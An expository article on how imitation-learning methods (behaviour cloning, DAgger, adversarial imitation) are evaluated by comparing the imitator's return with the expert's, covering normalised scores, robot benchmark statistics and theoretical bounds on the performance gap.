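# Evaluating imitation learning by comparing the imitator's reward with the expert's

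## How imitators are trained and scored against experts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns a task from recordings of an expert, which may be a person or another program. It suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Engineers have applied imitation learning to self-driving cars, helicopter flight and robot arms. To find out whether training worked, they usually run the imitator on the task, add up the reward it earns, and compare the total with the expert's.

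### States, actions and reward

A robot's task might be to carry a full cup of water across a room to a table. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, the cup's tilt, and the amount of water left. The action is a command to the motors. The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the current state and action. For example, a sharp turn at speed spills water. The reward is a score for each step. Here it is zero until the last step, when the robot earns one point for each per cent of the water that has reached the table. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in an episode, say 200. This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

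A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. One episode under a policy's control is a rollout, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. Chance can enter through the dynamics or through the policy, so each policy has a trajectory distribution: the probabilities of all the sequences it can produce. The return is the total reward in one episode. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ as

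$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big],$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and the average runs over the policy's trajectories. If $\pi^\star$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ the imitator, then $J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$ is the performance gap.

The expert in this definition does not have to be good at the task. Foster and colleagues let $\pi^\star$ be any policy, so the expert can be a person who spills a quarter of the water on every trip, with an expected return of 75. The word "expert" suggests skill, and Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, would reserve it for policies that someone has checked for optimality and call the rest "teachers". Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, keep "expert", the usual term in the literature, because "teacher" already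 has a meaning in knowledge distillation, where one neural network copies another's full output probabilities.

### Three ways to learn from an expert

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. A demonstration is one recorded episode of the expert's observations and actions, and cloning cuts a set of $n$ demonstrations into separate pairs: in this state, the expert did that. It then treats the pairs as an ordinary prediction exercise. In its most basic form it picks, from a set of candidate policies $\Pi$, the one that disagrees with the recorded actions least often:

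$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac{\text{number of recorded pairs }(s,a)\text{ with }\pi(s)\neq a}{nH},$$

where $s$ is a state from the demonstrations, $a$ is the action the expert took there, and $nH$ is the total number of pairs. The robot never has to move during training, which makes the method cheap. The weakness is that the training states come from the expert's trips while the imitator has to act in states that its own actions bring about. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, describe it, a small error can carry the policy outside the demonstrations, and further errors then compound. If the expert never let the cup tilt by twenty degrees, no recorded pair shows how to level it again.

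DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing pairs of states and expert actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) first train a policy on the expert's own episodes. They then let that policy act, ask the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached, add these labelled states to the data, and train again on all of it. After a number of rounds they keep the policy that does best on validation. In their experiment with the video game Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. A cloned player that ended up pressed against one therefore had no example of how to get free, and more recordings of the expert didn't help. With DAgger, the player got stuck in early rounds, received labels for those situations, and learned to get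 out. In a kart-racing game, a DAgger policy stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds. The method needs an expert who remains available throughout training, which for a human demonstrator can mean hours of labelling.

Adversarial imitation needs nothing from the expert beyond the initial demonstrations, but it needs a lot of interaction with the environment. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), a classifier $D(s,a)$ learns to distinguish the imitator's state–action pairs from the expert's, with outputs near 1 for the imitator and near 0 for the expert. The imitator then takes a step of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error improvement against a numerical signal) to reduce $\log D(s,a)$, which pushes it towards pairs that the classifier assigns to the expert. The two updates alternate. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can do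 no better than guess, and the imitator visits each state–action pair as often as the expert does. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, the method needed few demonstrations, but about as much interaction with the simulator as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

### The reward appears at the end

None of these methods uses the task's reward in training. Adversarial imitation uses the classifier's output as a substitute reward, but that output measures resemblance to the expert, not whether water was spilled. Chen and colleagues state the convention for their own experiments: "Rewards and success labels are used only for evaluation". One exception is Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's method, which trains on the environment's reward and uses the expert's behaviour as a guide, so that the imitator can outperform a mediocre expert.

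In simulated benchmarks, the reward hidden from the imitator is often the one the expert was trained on. Ho and Ermon trained experts by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost function, recorded them, trained imitators from the recordings without that function, and then used it to score the imitators. A human expert may also care about things the reward omits, such as not startling the dog while carrying a cup.

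When a task has no natural running score, researchers use the success rate, which is the share of rollouts that meet a stated criterion, such as delivering a cup at least nine-tenths full.

### Running the comparison

Gavenski and colleagues found that the methods they reviewed all follow some form of the same protocol. With the baselines written out, it goes like this:

1. Train the imitator on a set of demonstrations.
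2. Stop training and run the imitator for $N$ episodes. Published values of $N$ lie between 5 and 100.
3. Add up the reward in each episode, then average the $N$ returns and note their standard deviation.
4. Compare the average with the expert's.
5. Train other methods on the same demonstrations and run them the same way. Behaviour cloning is a frequent choice.

The standard deviation matters because a robot can average 75 either by spilling a quarter of the water every time or by delivering three full cups and dropping the fourth.

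If a test episode begins exactly where a demonstration began, the imitator can sometimes match the expert's reward by replaying what the expert did. Gavenski and colleagues note that researchers rarely report how they chose the random seeds that fix these starting positions, and that some use the same seeds for the expert and the imitator.

Average returns can also differ by chance. *Reliably compare algorithm performance*, a tutorial for the Python imitation-learning library imitation, uses CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Over ten episodes each, an expert averaged 138.9 and its behaviour-cloned copy 125.9. The difference was significant at the 5% level in a permutation test, which reshuffles the returns between the two groups to see how often chance alone would produce so large a lead. The tutorial also compared a clone of this expert with a clone of a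 weaker one. Their averages, 127.6 and 98.6, were more than twice as far apart, but the difference was not significant. The weaker clone's returns varied so widely, from 47 to 253, that ten episodes were too few to establish a difference. A nonsignificant result is therefore not enough to show that an imitator "matches" its expert.

Running more episodes gives a more reliable score only for the particular policy under test. Training the same method again from a different random start can produce a better or worse policy, so careful researchers also repeat the training. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) is a paper on offline reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field that learns from recordings that include the rewards. It averages over five training runs and evaluates each model for 50 episodes per task.

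### The normalised score

Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, since 200 points may be perfect in one and dismal in another. Many papers therefore rescale them:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{J(\text{imitator})-J(\text{random})}{J(\text{expert})-J(\text{random})}.$$

A policy that picks its actions at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Ho and Ermon plot their results on this scale and also give the raw returns, so one can check the arithmetic. These are their figures for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward:

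| Policy | Average return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning, 4 demonstrations | 51 | 0.01 |
| Behaviour cloning, 25 demonstrations | 3,384 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial imitation, 4 demonstrations | 3,614 | 1.01 |
| Expert | 3,571 | 1 |

Scores can also fall below 0, which means the imitator earned less reward than random movement would. On Ant, a four-legged robot, an older method called feature expectation matching scored about −0.46 with four demonstrations.

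The expert's reward is in the denominator, so the score depends on how good the expert was. Gavenski and colleagues give an example in which a random policy earns 0, the best possible result is 100, and an imitator earns 75. If the expert also earned 75, the imitator's score is $75/75=1$. If the expert earned 100, the score is $75/100=0.75$, even though the imitator performed the same. A score of 1 therefore means the imitator matched a particular expert, and a reader who doesn't know how good that expert was can't tell whether the imitator did the task well.

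Scores from different papers are easier to compare when they use the same reference expert. *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of recorded datasets, fixes one reference expert for each domain and multiplies the score by 100. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) still reports imitation results this way. But some of the datasets come from mediocre policies, and an imitator trained on one of those is scored against an expert whose data it never saw.

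An imitator that delivers 90% of the water after learning from an expert who delivers 75% scores 1.2. A score above 1 means that the imitator did the task better than the expert, but if anything it is a sign that the two behave differently. Gavenski and colleagues read such results as a hint that the demonstrations were less than ideal or that the policy hasn't learned the expert's exact behaviour. This can happen harmlessly, since a cloned policy that always takes the expert's most common action may leave out the expert's occasional slips. A small excess may also be noise. The adversarial imitator's lead on Hopper is 43 points, and the expert's own returns had a standard deviation of 184.

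### Three questions behind one comparison

Performance-only evaluation means judging an imitator solely by its return or success rate relative to the expert's. Someone who relies on this evaluation may also want to know how many demonstrations training needs, whether the imitator acts like the expert, or whether it will still perform well when conditions change.

Comparing the imitator's reward with the expert's is best suited to studying how many demonstrations an imitator needs. Sample complexity is the number needed to bring the performance gap below a chosen level, and researchers measure it by training on datasets of different sizes and measuring the gap for each. Ho and Ermon did this for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. Their adversarial method matched the expert's return with 80 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning reached a normalised score of only about 0.59 with 240. Theorists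 also prove bounds on how the gap depends on the number of demonstrations.

Return measures only indirectly how closely the imitator acts like the expert, which is called imitation fidelity. Two robots might both deliver 75% of the water, one by following the wall and the other by crossing the middle of the room. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that the field has no single view on how much this difference matters, with some tasks requiring the expert's precise path and others allowing a different path to a similar result. When fidelity does matter, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a natural measure, a divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and the imitator's, which can be computed without any reward.

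Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, such as when someone moves the table, lays a rug or hands the robot a taller cup. The standard protocol usually tests the imitator in the same environment that produced the demonstrations. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mimicry* that an imitator can earn a high average reward there by memorising most trajectories and still fail in new situations. They propose varying the conditions in controlled steps, measuring how far each variation is from the training conditions, and reporting the greatest distance at which the success rate still reaches a chosen threshold. Two imitators with the same score in the original room could differ widely on this measure if one fails as soon as the table moves and the other gets worse gradually as the room changes.

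## What published studies measure

Gavenski and colleagues, whose survey describes the standard protocol, also counted the measures and test environments that imitation-learning researchers use. They started from two earlier surveys, published in 2017 and 2021, and followed citations from there to find more papers. They included work on imitation learning and on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, but excluded papers that used imitation for something other than training agents. They accepted only peer-reviewed work, except for preprints posted since 2023, which added one paper.

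### Fifty metrics and 66 environments

The survey divides metrics into three classes. Behaviour metrics compare the imitator with the expert. Domain metrics record things that matter in one field, such as a car's traffic infractions or the time a robot arm takes to put blocks in order. Model metrics describe the trained network, such as how often it predicts the right action.

Gavenski and colleagues report that behaviour metrics are the most common class, but they include return, normalised score and success rate in that class, so the finding doesn't mean that researchers usually check how the imitator behaves. Within the class, researchers most often compare rewards. Distances, such as the gap between the imitator's and the expert's trajectories, come second. The class also includes questionnaires and Turing tests, in which people watch a recording and guess whether a human or a program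 was in control.

Gavenski and colleagues found 50 metrics. Researchers had used the 41 quantitative ones 109 times in total and the nine qualitative ones only ten times, so eight of the nine qualitative metrics appeared once each. Qualitative metrics are probably used less because they take more effort, since a questionnaire needs careful design and a Turing test needs people to watch many videos. The 109 uses include distances, infractions and prediction accuracy, and a paper that reports three quantitative metrics counts three times, so the figure is not the number of studies that rely on reward alone.

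Fifty metrics may also measure fewer than fifty different things, because the survey counts each new equation or context separately. In *RoboEval* (2025), for example, which tests policies on two-armed robot tasks, the three measures of path length correlated at 0.95 or more, so reporting all three would add little information to reporting one.

The 66 environments in the survey are just as scattered, and 42 of them appear only once. No simulator appears twice in the work on self-driving. Returns can be compared between methods only when the methods run in the same environment, so a reader can't rank those driving systems from their published scores.

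Five of the six most popular environments, including CartPole and Hopper, are what Gavenski and colleagues call validation environments, which are simple tests of whether a method can learn a task at all. Every CartPole episode starts with the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity each between −0.05 and 0.05, so an imitator can match the expert there after being tested on very few new situations.

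### Success rate still dominates

The dominant metric for robots is the success rate, according to Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. They complained that papers often omit the number of runs, the starting conditions and even the definition of success. When three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over, two thought it had failed and the third thought it had succeeded.

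Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, audited five widely used simulated benchmarks and found that most papers still report only an average score, usually a success rate. They counted 551 papers with results on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions, including 79 from March 2026. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, describe the same practice in tests of household chores, where the score depends only on where the objects end up. Some researchers add detail. For example, *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a model for humanoid robots, gives partial credit in tests on physical robots for completing some phases of a task.

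These robot papers often compare a policy with the best earlier policy rather than with the expert. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) included the expert comparison by timing people who operated the test robot by remote control. It tested four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The best model took about seven times as long per operation as the people did, with each unrecoverable failure counted as the full time limit. A success rate doesn't show that gap if the time limit is generous.

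Success rates from different papers often measure different events. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 papers on robot hands. About half use reinforcement learning in simulation, and many of the rest use demonstrations. Of the 113 papers, 98 state a success criterion, and no two state the same one. One requires the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. When researchers re-ran another team's grasps in a different simulator with lower friction, the success rate fell from 54% to about half that.

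### How much the scores can establish

Tests on physical robots usually involve few trials. Of the 113 papers, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, and Abuelsamen found no trial count in 19 of those. Among papers that give a number per task or condition, the most common is ten. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition and that none reported a confidence interval. Arkhangelskiy's sample is small, and Arkhangelskiy works for the company behind a rival scoring method, but the findings are consistent with Abuelsamen's.

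Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval for working out what a small test can establish. If a robot succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials, the interval runs between

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right),$$

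where $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Seven successes in ten give a range from 40% to 89%. If the expert succeeds 85% of the time, this robot may be its equal or may be only half as reliable. Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, according to *Physical AI*.

Simulators make larger tests affordable, but an average on its own can still leave the result open. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 475 of 500 episodes and a new one succeeds in 485, with both facing the same 500 starting positions. For a single task, the test that Jiang and colleagues use comes down to

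$$Z=\frac{L}{\sqrt{\frac{S}{S-1}\left(m-\frac{L^2}{S}\right)}},$$

where $S$ is the number of episodes, $L$ is the new policy's lead in successes, and $m$ is the number of episodes in which exactly one of the two policies succeeded. The lead is significant at the 5% level if $Z$ exceeds 1.645. If the new policy failed only where the old one had also failed, $m$ is 10 and $Z$ is about 3.2. If the two never failed in the same episode, $m$ is 40 and $Z$ is about 1.58, just short of significance. A paper that reports only "95%" and "97%" doesn't tell the reader which of these happened.

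Jiang and colleagues applied this reasoning to papers that claimed to beat the previous best score. On LIBERO, only 19.8% of the claims were significant regardless of the episode-by-episode results. On RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark with more varied scenes and fewer published results, the share was 73.7%. Many of the other gains may still be real, and publishing the outcome of each episode could have settled some of these cases.

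Choosing which version of a policy to report also distorts the comparison. *GR00T N1* gives success rates over 100 simulated trials, but it follows the benchmark RoboCasa in reporting the best score among the last five saved versions of the model. If all five versions had a true success rate of 60% and their tests were independent, the best score would average about 66%, while an expert scored only once would get no such increase. As a remedy, *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends reporting the trials that helped to improve a system separately from those that measure its final performance.

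Even a precise success rate may not measure the ability that readers infer from it. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network with no language component on LIBERO, giving it a task number in place of each written instruction. Its success rates on the benchmark's four parts ranged from 92% to 100%, and three were within one percentage point of the best published result. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a policy understands instructions, though some high-scoring policies may well do so.

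### What a count of papers can show

A literature count is good evidence of what authors report, and some of its errors have a known direction. If Abuelsamen overlooked a trial count in a paper, that paper would be counted as not giving one, so the number of papers without a trial count may be too high. Jiang and colleagues may have missed LIBERO papers that their databases didn't index, so the true total may be higher than 551.

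These counts don't show whether the missing measurements would have changed anyone's conclusion. An imitator that nobody put through a Turing test might have passed it easily. The counts also can't be combined into a trend, because Gavenski and colleagues counted uses of metrics across imitation learning, Abuelsamen counted papers about robot hands, and Jiang and colleagues counted claimed records on particular benchmarks. A measure may be popular because it is good or merely because it is convenient.

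### The case for judging by performance

Return and success rate are convenient measures. Anyone can run a policy and add up its reward, whatever method produced it. Measuring the distance from the expert requires the expert's trajectories or actions, and some imitation methods learn from recordings that contain no actions. Simulators also compute the reward automatically, so Jiang and colleagues could run 10,000 rollouts per policy in one of their checks. They still consider the benchmarks they criticise useful for debugging and for comparing a policy with its earlier versions. These measures are much less convenient on a physical robot, because somebody has to watch each rollout.

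Performance is also closer to what most users want. A measure of distance can rank a robot that follows the expert's path but stops just short of the goal above one that gets there by another route. Gavenski and colleagues argue that the ultimate goal of imitation learning is to accomplish a task using the expert's data, "not simply to copy the actions". Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's method is meant to outperform a mediocre expert, which makes sense only if the goal is something like accomplishing the task.

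Gavenski and colleagues support their argument with a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square. The expert's 11 demonstrations take several routes, and an imitator copies the most common recorded action in each square. In one square that action is "left", and in the square to its left it is "right", so the imitator moves back and forth between the two forever. It does this from half of the possible starting squares. Comparing its actions with the demonstrations would show that it always chooses the expert's most frequent move, while its success rate would show that it often fails to reach the goal.

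I find this convincing as an argument for measuring performance, but not as an argument for measuring nothing else.

 

Gavenski and colleagues expect an imitator to cope with states that the demonstrations never covered, but a high score from familiar starting positions is little evidence that it can. They also point out that demonstrations can leave out goals such as safety. An imitator that learns from a careless driver may match that driver's score on ordinary roads but be dangerous in an emergency.

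A single score is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a behaviour-cloned policy that had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. The robot completed the task in only 4 of 23 attempts. Records of each step showed that it flipped the pancake all 23 times, and that almost all of its trouble came from picking it up afterwards.

Gavenski and colleagues mainly complain that researchers seldom use the standard procedure to measure anything except overall performance. They cite four studies that use it to measure sample complexity, and one, by a team that included Gavenski, that repeats it with experts of different skill to see how much a flawed expert reduces an imitator's performance. Such tests are easy to add because they need no new metric, only extra training runs and sometimes new demonstrations. They still can't show whether the imitator acts like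 the expert, because they measure only return.

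## What theory says about return and the number of demonstrations

A learning curve plots the performance gap against the number of demonstrations, so researchers can read the sample complexity from it. If a method's gap is above ten points with 10 demonstrations and below ten points with 20, its sample complexity for a ten-point gap is more than 10 and at most 20 demonstrations.

Most theory of imitation learning also concerns the gap between the expert's reward and the imitator's. Theorists prove that the gap can't exceed some formula in $n$, the number of demonstrations, and then solve for the $n$ that makes the formula small enough. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) formally requires enough demonstrations to keep the gap below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every expert in a known class and every reward. A learning curve covers one expert,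 one reward and one environment, so the gap it shows can shrink much faster than the theory guarantees.

### From errors per step to lost reward

The classical bound for behaviour cloning links the gap to how often the imitator picks a wrong action. Let $R$ be the largest total reward an episode can yield, with zero the smallest. Let $L$ be the imitator's average error per step on the expert's states:

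$$L=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr\big[\hat\pi(s_h)\neq\pi^\star(s_h)\big],$$

where $s_h$ is the state the expert reaches at step $h$. If neither policy acts at random, the argument takes three steps:

1. Start the expert and the imitator in the same state and give them the same luck. They do exactly the same things until the imitator first picks a different action.
2. That first disagreement happens in a state on the expert's path. Adding up the chances of error over all $H$ steps, the probability that the two ever part is at most $HL$.
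3. If they never part, they earn the same return. If they do part, the imitator loses at most $R$.

Therefore

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le R\cdot H\cdot L.$$

Suppose a simulated walker earns one point for every step it stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so that $H=R=1{,}000$. If the imitator picks the expert's action in 99.9% of the states the expert visits, then $L=0.001$ and the bound on the gap between their returns is $1{,}000\times1{,}000\times0.001=1{,}000$ points. The gap could never be larger than that anyway, because the expert can't earn more than 1,000 points and the imitator can't earn less than zero. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most ten points, the imitator would need an error rate of one in 100,000.

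No proof can improve the bound for every task, because an imitator with very high accuracy on the demonstrations can still earn almost any return. An imitator that always errs at the first step but would copy the other 999 perfectly also has $L=0.001$. If that error makes it fall over, it earns nothing, and if the error is harmless, the gap is zero. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the episode and each one is fatal, the gap is about 368 points.

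Interactive methods such as DAgger have a different bound. Let $\mu$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove the result by imagining a series of mixed policies, in which the imitator acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert for the rest. At $k=0$ the expert does everything, and at $k=H$ the imitator does. Raising $k$ by one changes a single action, in a state that the imitator's own actions brought about. That change costs at most $\mu$, and only if the imitator's action there is wrong. Adding up the $H$ changes gives

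$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mu\cdot H\cdot L,$$

where $L$ is now the average error on the imitator's states.

If the walker loses at most five points from a stumble before the expert could steady it, then $\mu=5$, and the same error rate of 0.001 gives a bound of $5\times1{,}000\times0.001=5$ points. If a stumble is always fatal, $\mu$ can be as high as 1,000, and the bound is no better than the classical one.

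The two error rates can be very different, though. A cloned walker might have an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states and 0.3 on its own states, because it spends much of its time in positions the expert never reached. The interactive bound would then be 1,500 points, which is useless. The demonstrations can't be used to estimate the second rate, so DAgger has to query the expert on the imitator's states.

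### Better guarantees for behaviour cloning

With enough demonstrations, cloning makes $L$ roughly proportional to $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The classical bound then becomes $RH\log|\Pi|/n$. If every step can earn a point, so that $R=H$, doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to keep the bound the same. This made cloning look unsuitable for long tasks.

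Foster and colleagues showed that it often isn't. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which many practitioners already use:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)},$$

where $\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)$ is the probability that the candidate policy gives to the action the expert took at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. Giving that action a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and giving it 0.01 costs about 4.6. Minimising the sum selects the policy under which the recorded episodes, taken whole, are most probable. Standard statistical results then limit how far the imitator's trajectory distribution can be from the expert's.

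The classical proof picks up its factor of $H$ by adding the chances of error at each step. Foster and colleagues instead work with the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. The gap is at most $R$ times this probability, which is the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control, because the two share a path until they part. For a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state, the result is

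$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The horizon no longer appears.

For the walker, with a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about $140{,}000/n$, so guaranteeing a gap of at most ten points takes about 14,000 demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's clone needed 25 to reach 95% of the expert's score on Hopper. The formula is much too conservative to predict how many demonstrations a task needs, but it shows how that number grows as the task changes.

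The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through $\log|\Pi|$. With parameter sharing, where one network chooses the action at every step, the number of candidate policies doesn't depend on the episode's length. Foster and colleagues say that virtually all practical imitation learning uses parameter sharing. If the imitator instead learns a separate rule for each of 1,000 steps, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 1,000 times as large and the bound regains its factor of $H$. DAgger then has an advantage, because its bound has $\mu$ in place of the $R$ in cloning's bound.

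With parameter sharing, no method can improve on the $H/n$ rate in every task. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and $\mu=1$ in which every algorithm, interactive or not, has a gap of at least a constant times $H/n$. Interaction may still help in some tasks.

Counting disagreements with the recorded actions, instead of using the logarithmic loss, gives the same rate if cloning finds a deterministic policy that agrees with every action. Training on real data rarely achieves full agreement, and any remaining disagreements can bring back the factor of $H$, whereas the guarantee for the logarithmic loss still holds when training is imperfect.

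Experts who act partly at random are harder to match. Suppose an expert tosses a coin between a route worth 100 points and one worth 50, and the imitator copies the proportions it sees. After 100 demonstrations its estimate is typically off by five percentage points, which changes the return by 2.5 points. Halving that error takes 400 demonstrations. In the worst case, the bound for such experts shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. The wrong proportion changes the return only if one route is worse, in which case an expert who sometimes takes it is suboptimal. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) describes the slow rate as unavoidable when the expert may be suboptimal. Foster and colleagues' full bound also depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the return, so a slightly random expert loosens it only a little.

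The table compares the bounds under parameter sharing, leaving out constants. The third column is for the case where each step can earn one point, so $R=H$.

| Method and expert | Bound on the gap | Demonstrations needed when the task is twice as long | Demonstrations needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, classical analysis | $RH\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | 4 times as many | 2 times as many |
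| DAgger, with $\mu$ fixed | $\mu H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss, deterministic expert | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss, random expert, worst case | $R\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ | 4 times as many | 4 times as many |

### Testing the prediction about horizon

Foster and colleagues checked the theory with learning curves for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and the Atari game BeamRider. They trained or downloaded a neural-network expert, switched off its randomness, and recorded episodes of 50 to 500 steps. The imitator was a network of the same design with fresh random weights, so it could represent the expert. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every horizon. With $R$ roughly constant, the theory predicts that longer episodes won't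 widen the gap.

In Walker2d, the gap for a given number of demonstrations was about the same at all horizons. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly as episodes got longer. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because longer episodes contain more data. For example, 100 demonstrations of 500 steps contain ten times as many state–action pairs as 100 of 50 steps.

Both tasks were chosen because they don't get harder with length. When a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, the gap grew with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policy that longer strings require, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. Their explanation fits the theory, but it means that the formula is horizon-independent only when $R$ and $\log|\Pi|$ are held fixed, and a longer task often changes one or the other.

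### What theorists added in 2025 and 2026

Foster and colleagues' main results assume that the expert is one of the candidate policies. This assumption fails when, for example, a robot without a microphone imitates a person who reacts to the sound of a kettle. The robot can't copy that person however many demonstrations it gets. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the horizon $H$ matters again in such cases. In the paper's example, one candidate comes very close to the expert, but cloning with the logarithmic loss picks another whose error is larger by a factor of about $H$. More demonstrations don't fix this, so the learning curve levels off above zero. Any method that adds up a loss step by step can have this problem, including interactive ones. The paper describes an estimator that avoids it, but the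 computation is impractical.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much this assumption matters in language models. They improved a model by reinforcement learning, then trained a copy of the original model on the improved model's answers. The copy could therefore represent its expert. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, ordinary cloning matched the expert, and an interactive method gave neither higher accuracy nor faster learning. When the demonstrations for a school mathematics test came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far more capable model, the student fell well short of it. They also prove that cloning can fail in this way when an episode has only one step, so compounding errors can't be the whole explanation.

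Interaction can help an imitator that is too small to copy its expert. Suppose the expert chooses between two equally good routes according to some complicated pattern. Copying the pattern takes a large network, but a small one can recognise that the routes are equally good. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, present a method called OVI that needs to represent only the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action. They prove that no method can learn under this condition from recordings alone without further assumptions. In their experiments, OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger by the most when the imitator's network was much narrower than the expert's. To guarantee a return within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, OVI needs a number of expert queries that grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the gap takes 16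 times as many. OVI aims only to match the expert's return, and it may visit different states.

When the recordings contain noise, the imitator can be compared with either the noisy expert or the clean one. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a good expert whose actions are occasionally replaced by random ones. Matching the noisy expert's return is no harder than it would be without noise, but matching the clean expert's return from recordings can take a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon. If 1% of actions are noise, only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps contains no noise. An imitator that can query the noisy expert in the states it reaches itself can match the clean expert in a number of rounds that grows only with the square of the horizon, at least if the noise distribution is known. Two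 researchers could therefore report very different sample complexities from the same recordings if one used the noisy expert's return as the target and the other used the clean expert's.

Robots' actions are usually continuous, which can make the bounds above useless. If the expert turns a wheel by 12 degrees and the imitator turns it by 12.001, that counts as a disagreement, so the error rate $L$ can be 1 even for an excellent imitator. The difficulty goes beyond how $L$ counts disagreements. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some tasks, any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recordings makes errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in stable systems, where small disturbances die out.

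Their proof leaves several ways to avoid the problem. The imitator can commit to several actions at a time, or generate its actions with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it. Both helped in their simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states can also prevent the problem. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. This is consistent with the proof, which is about worst cases.

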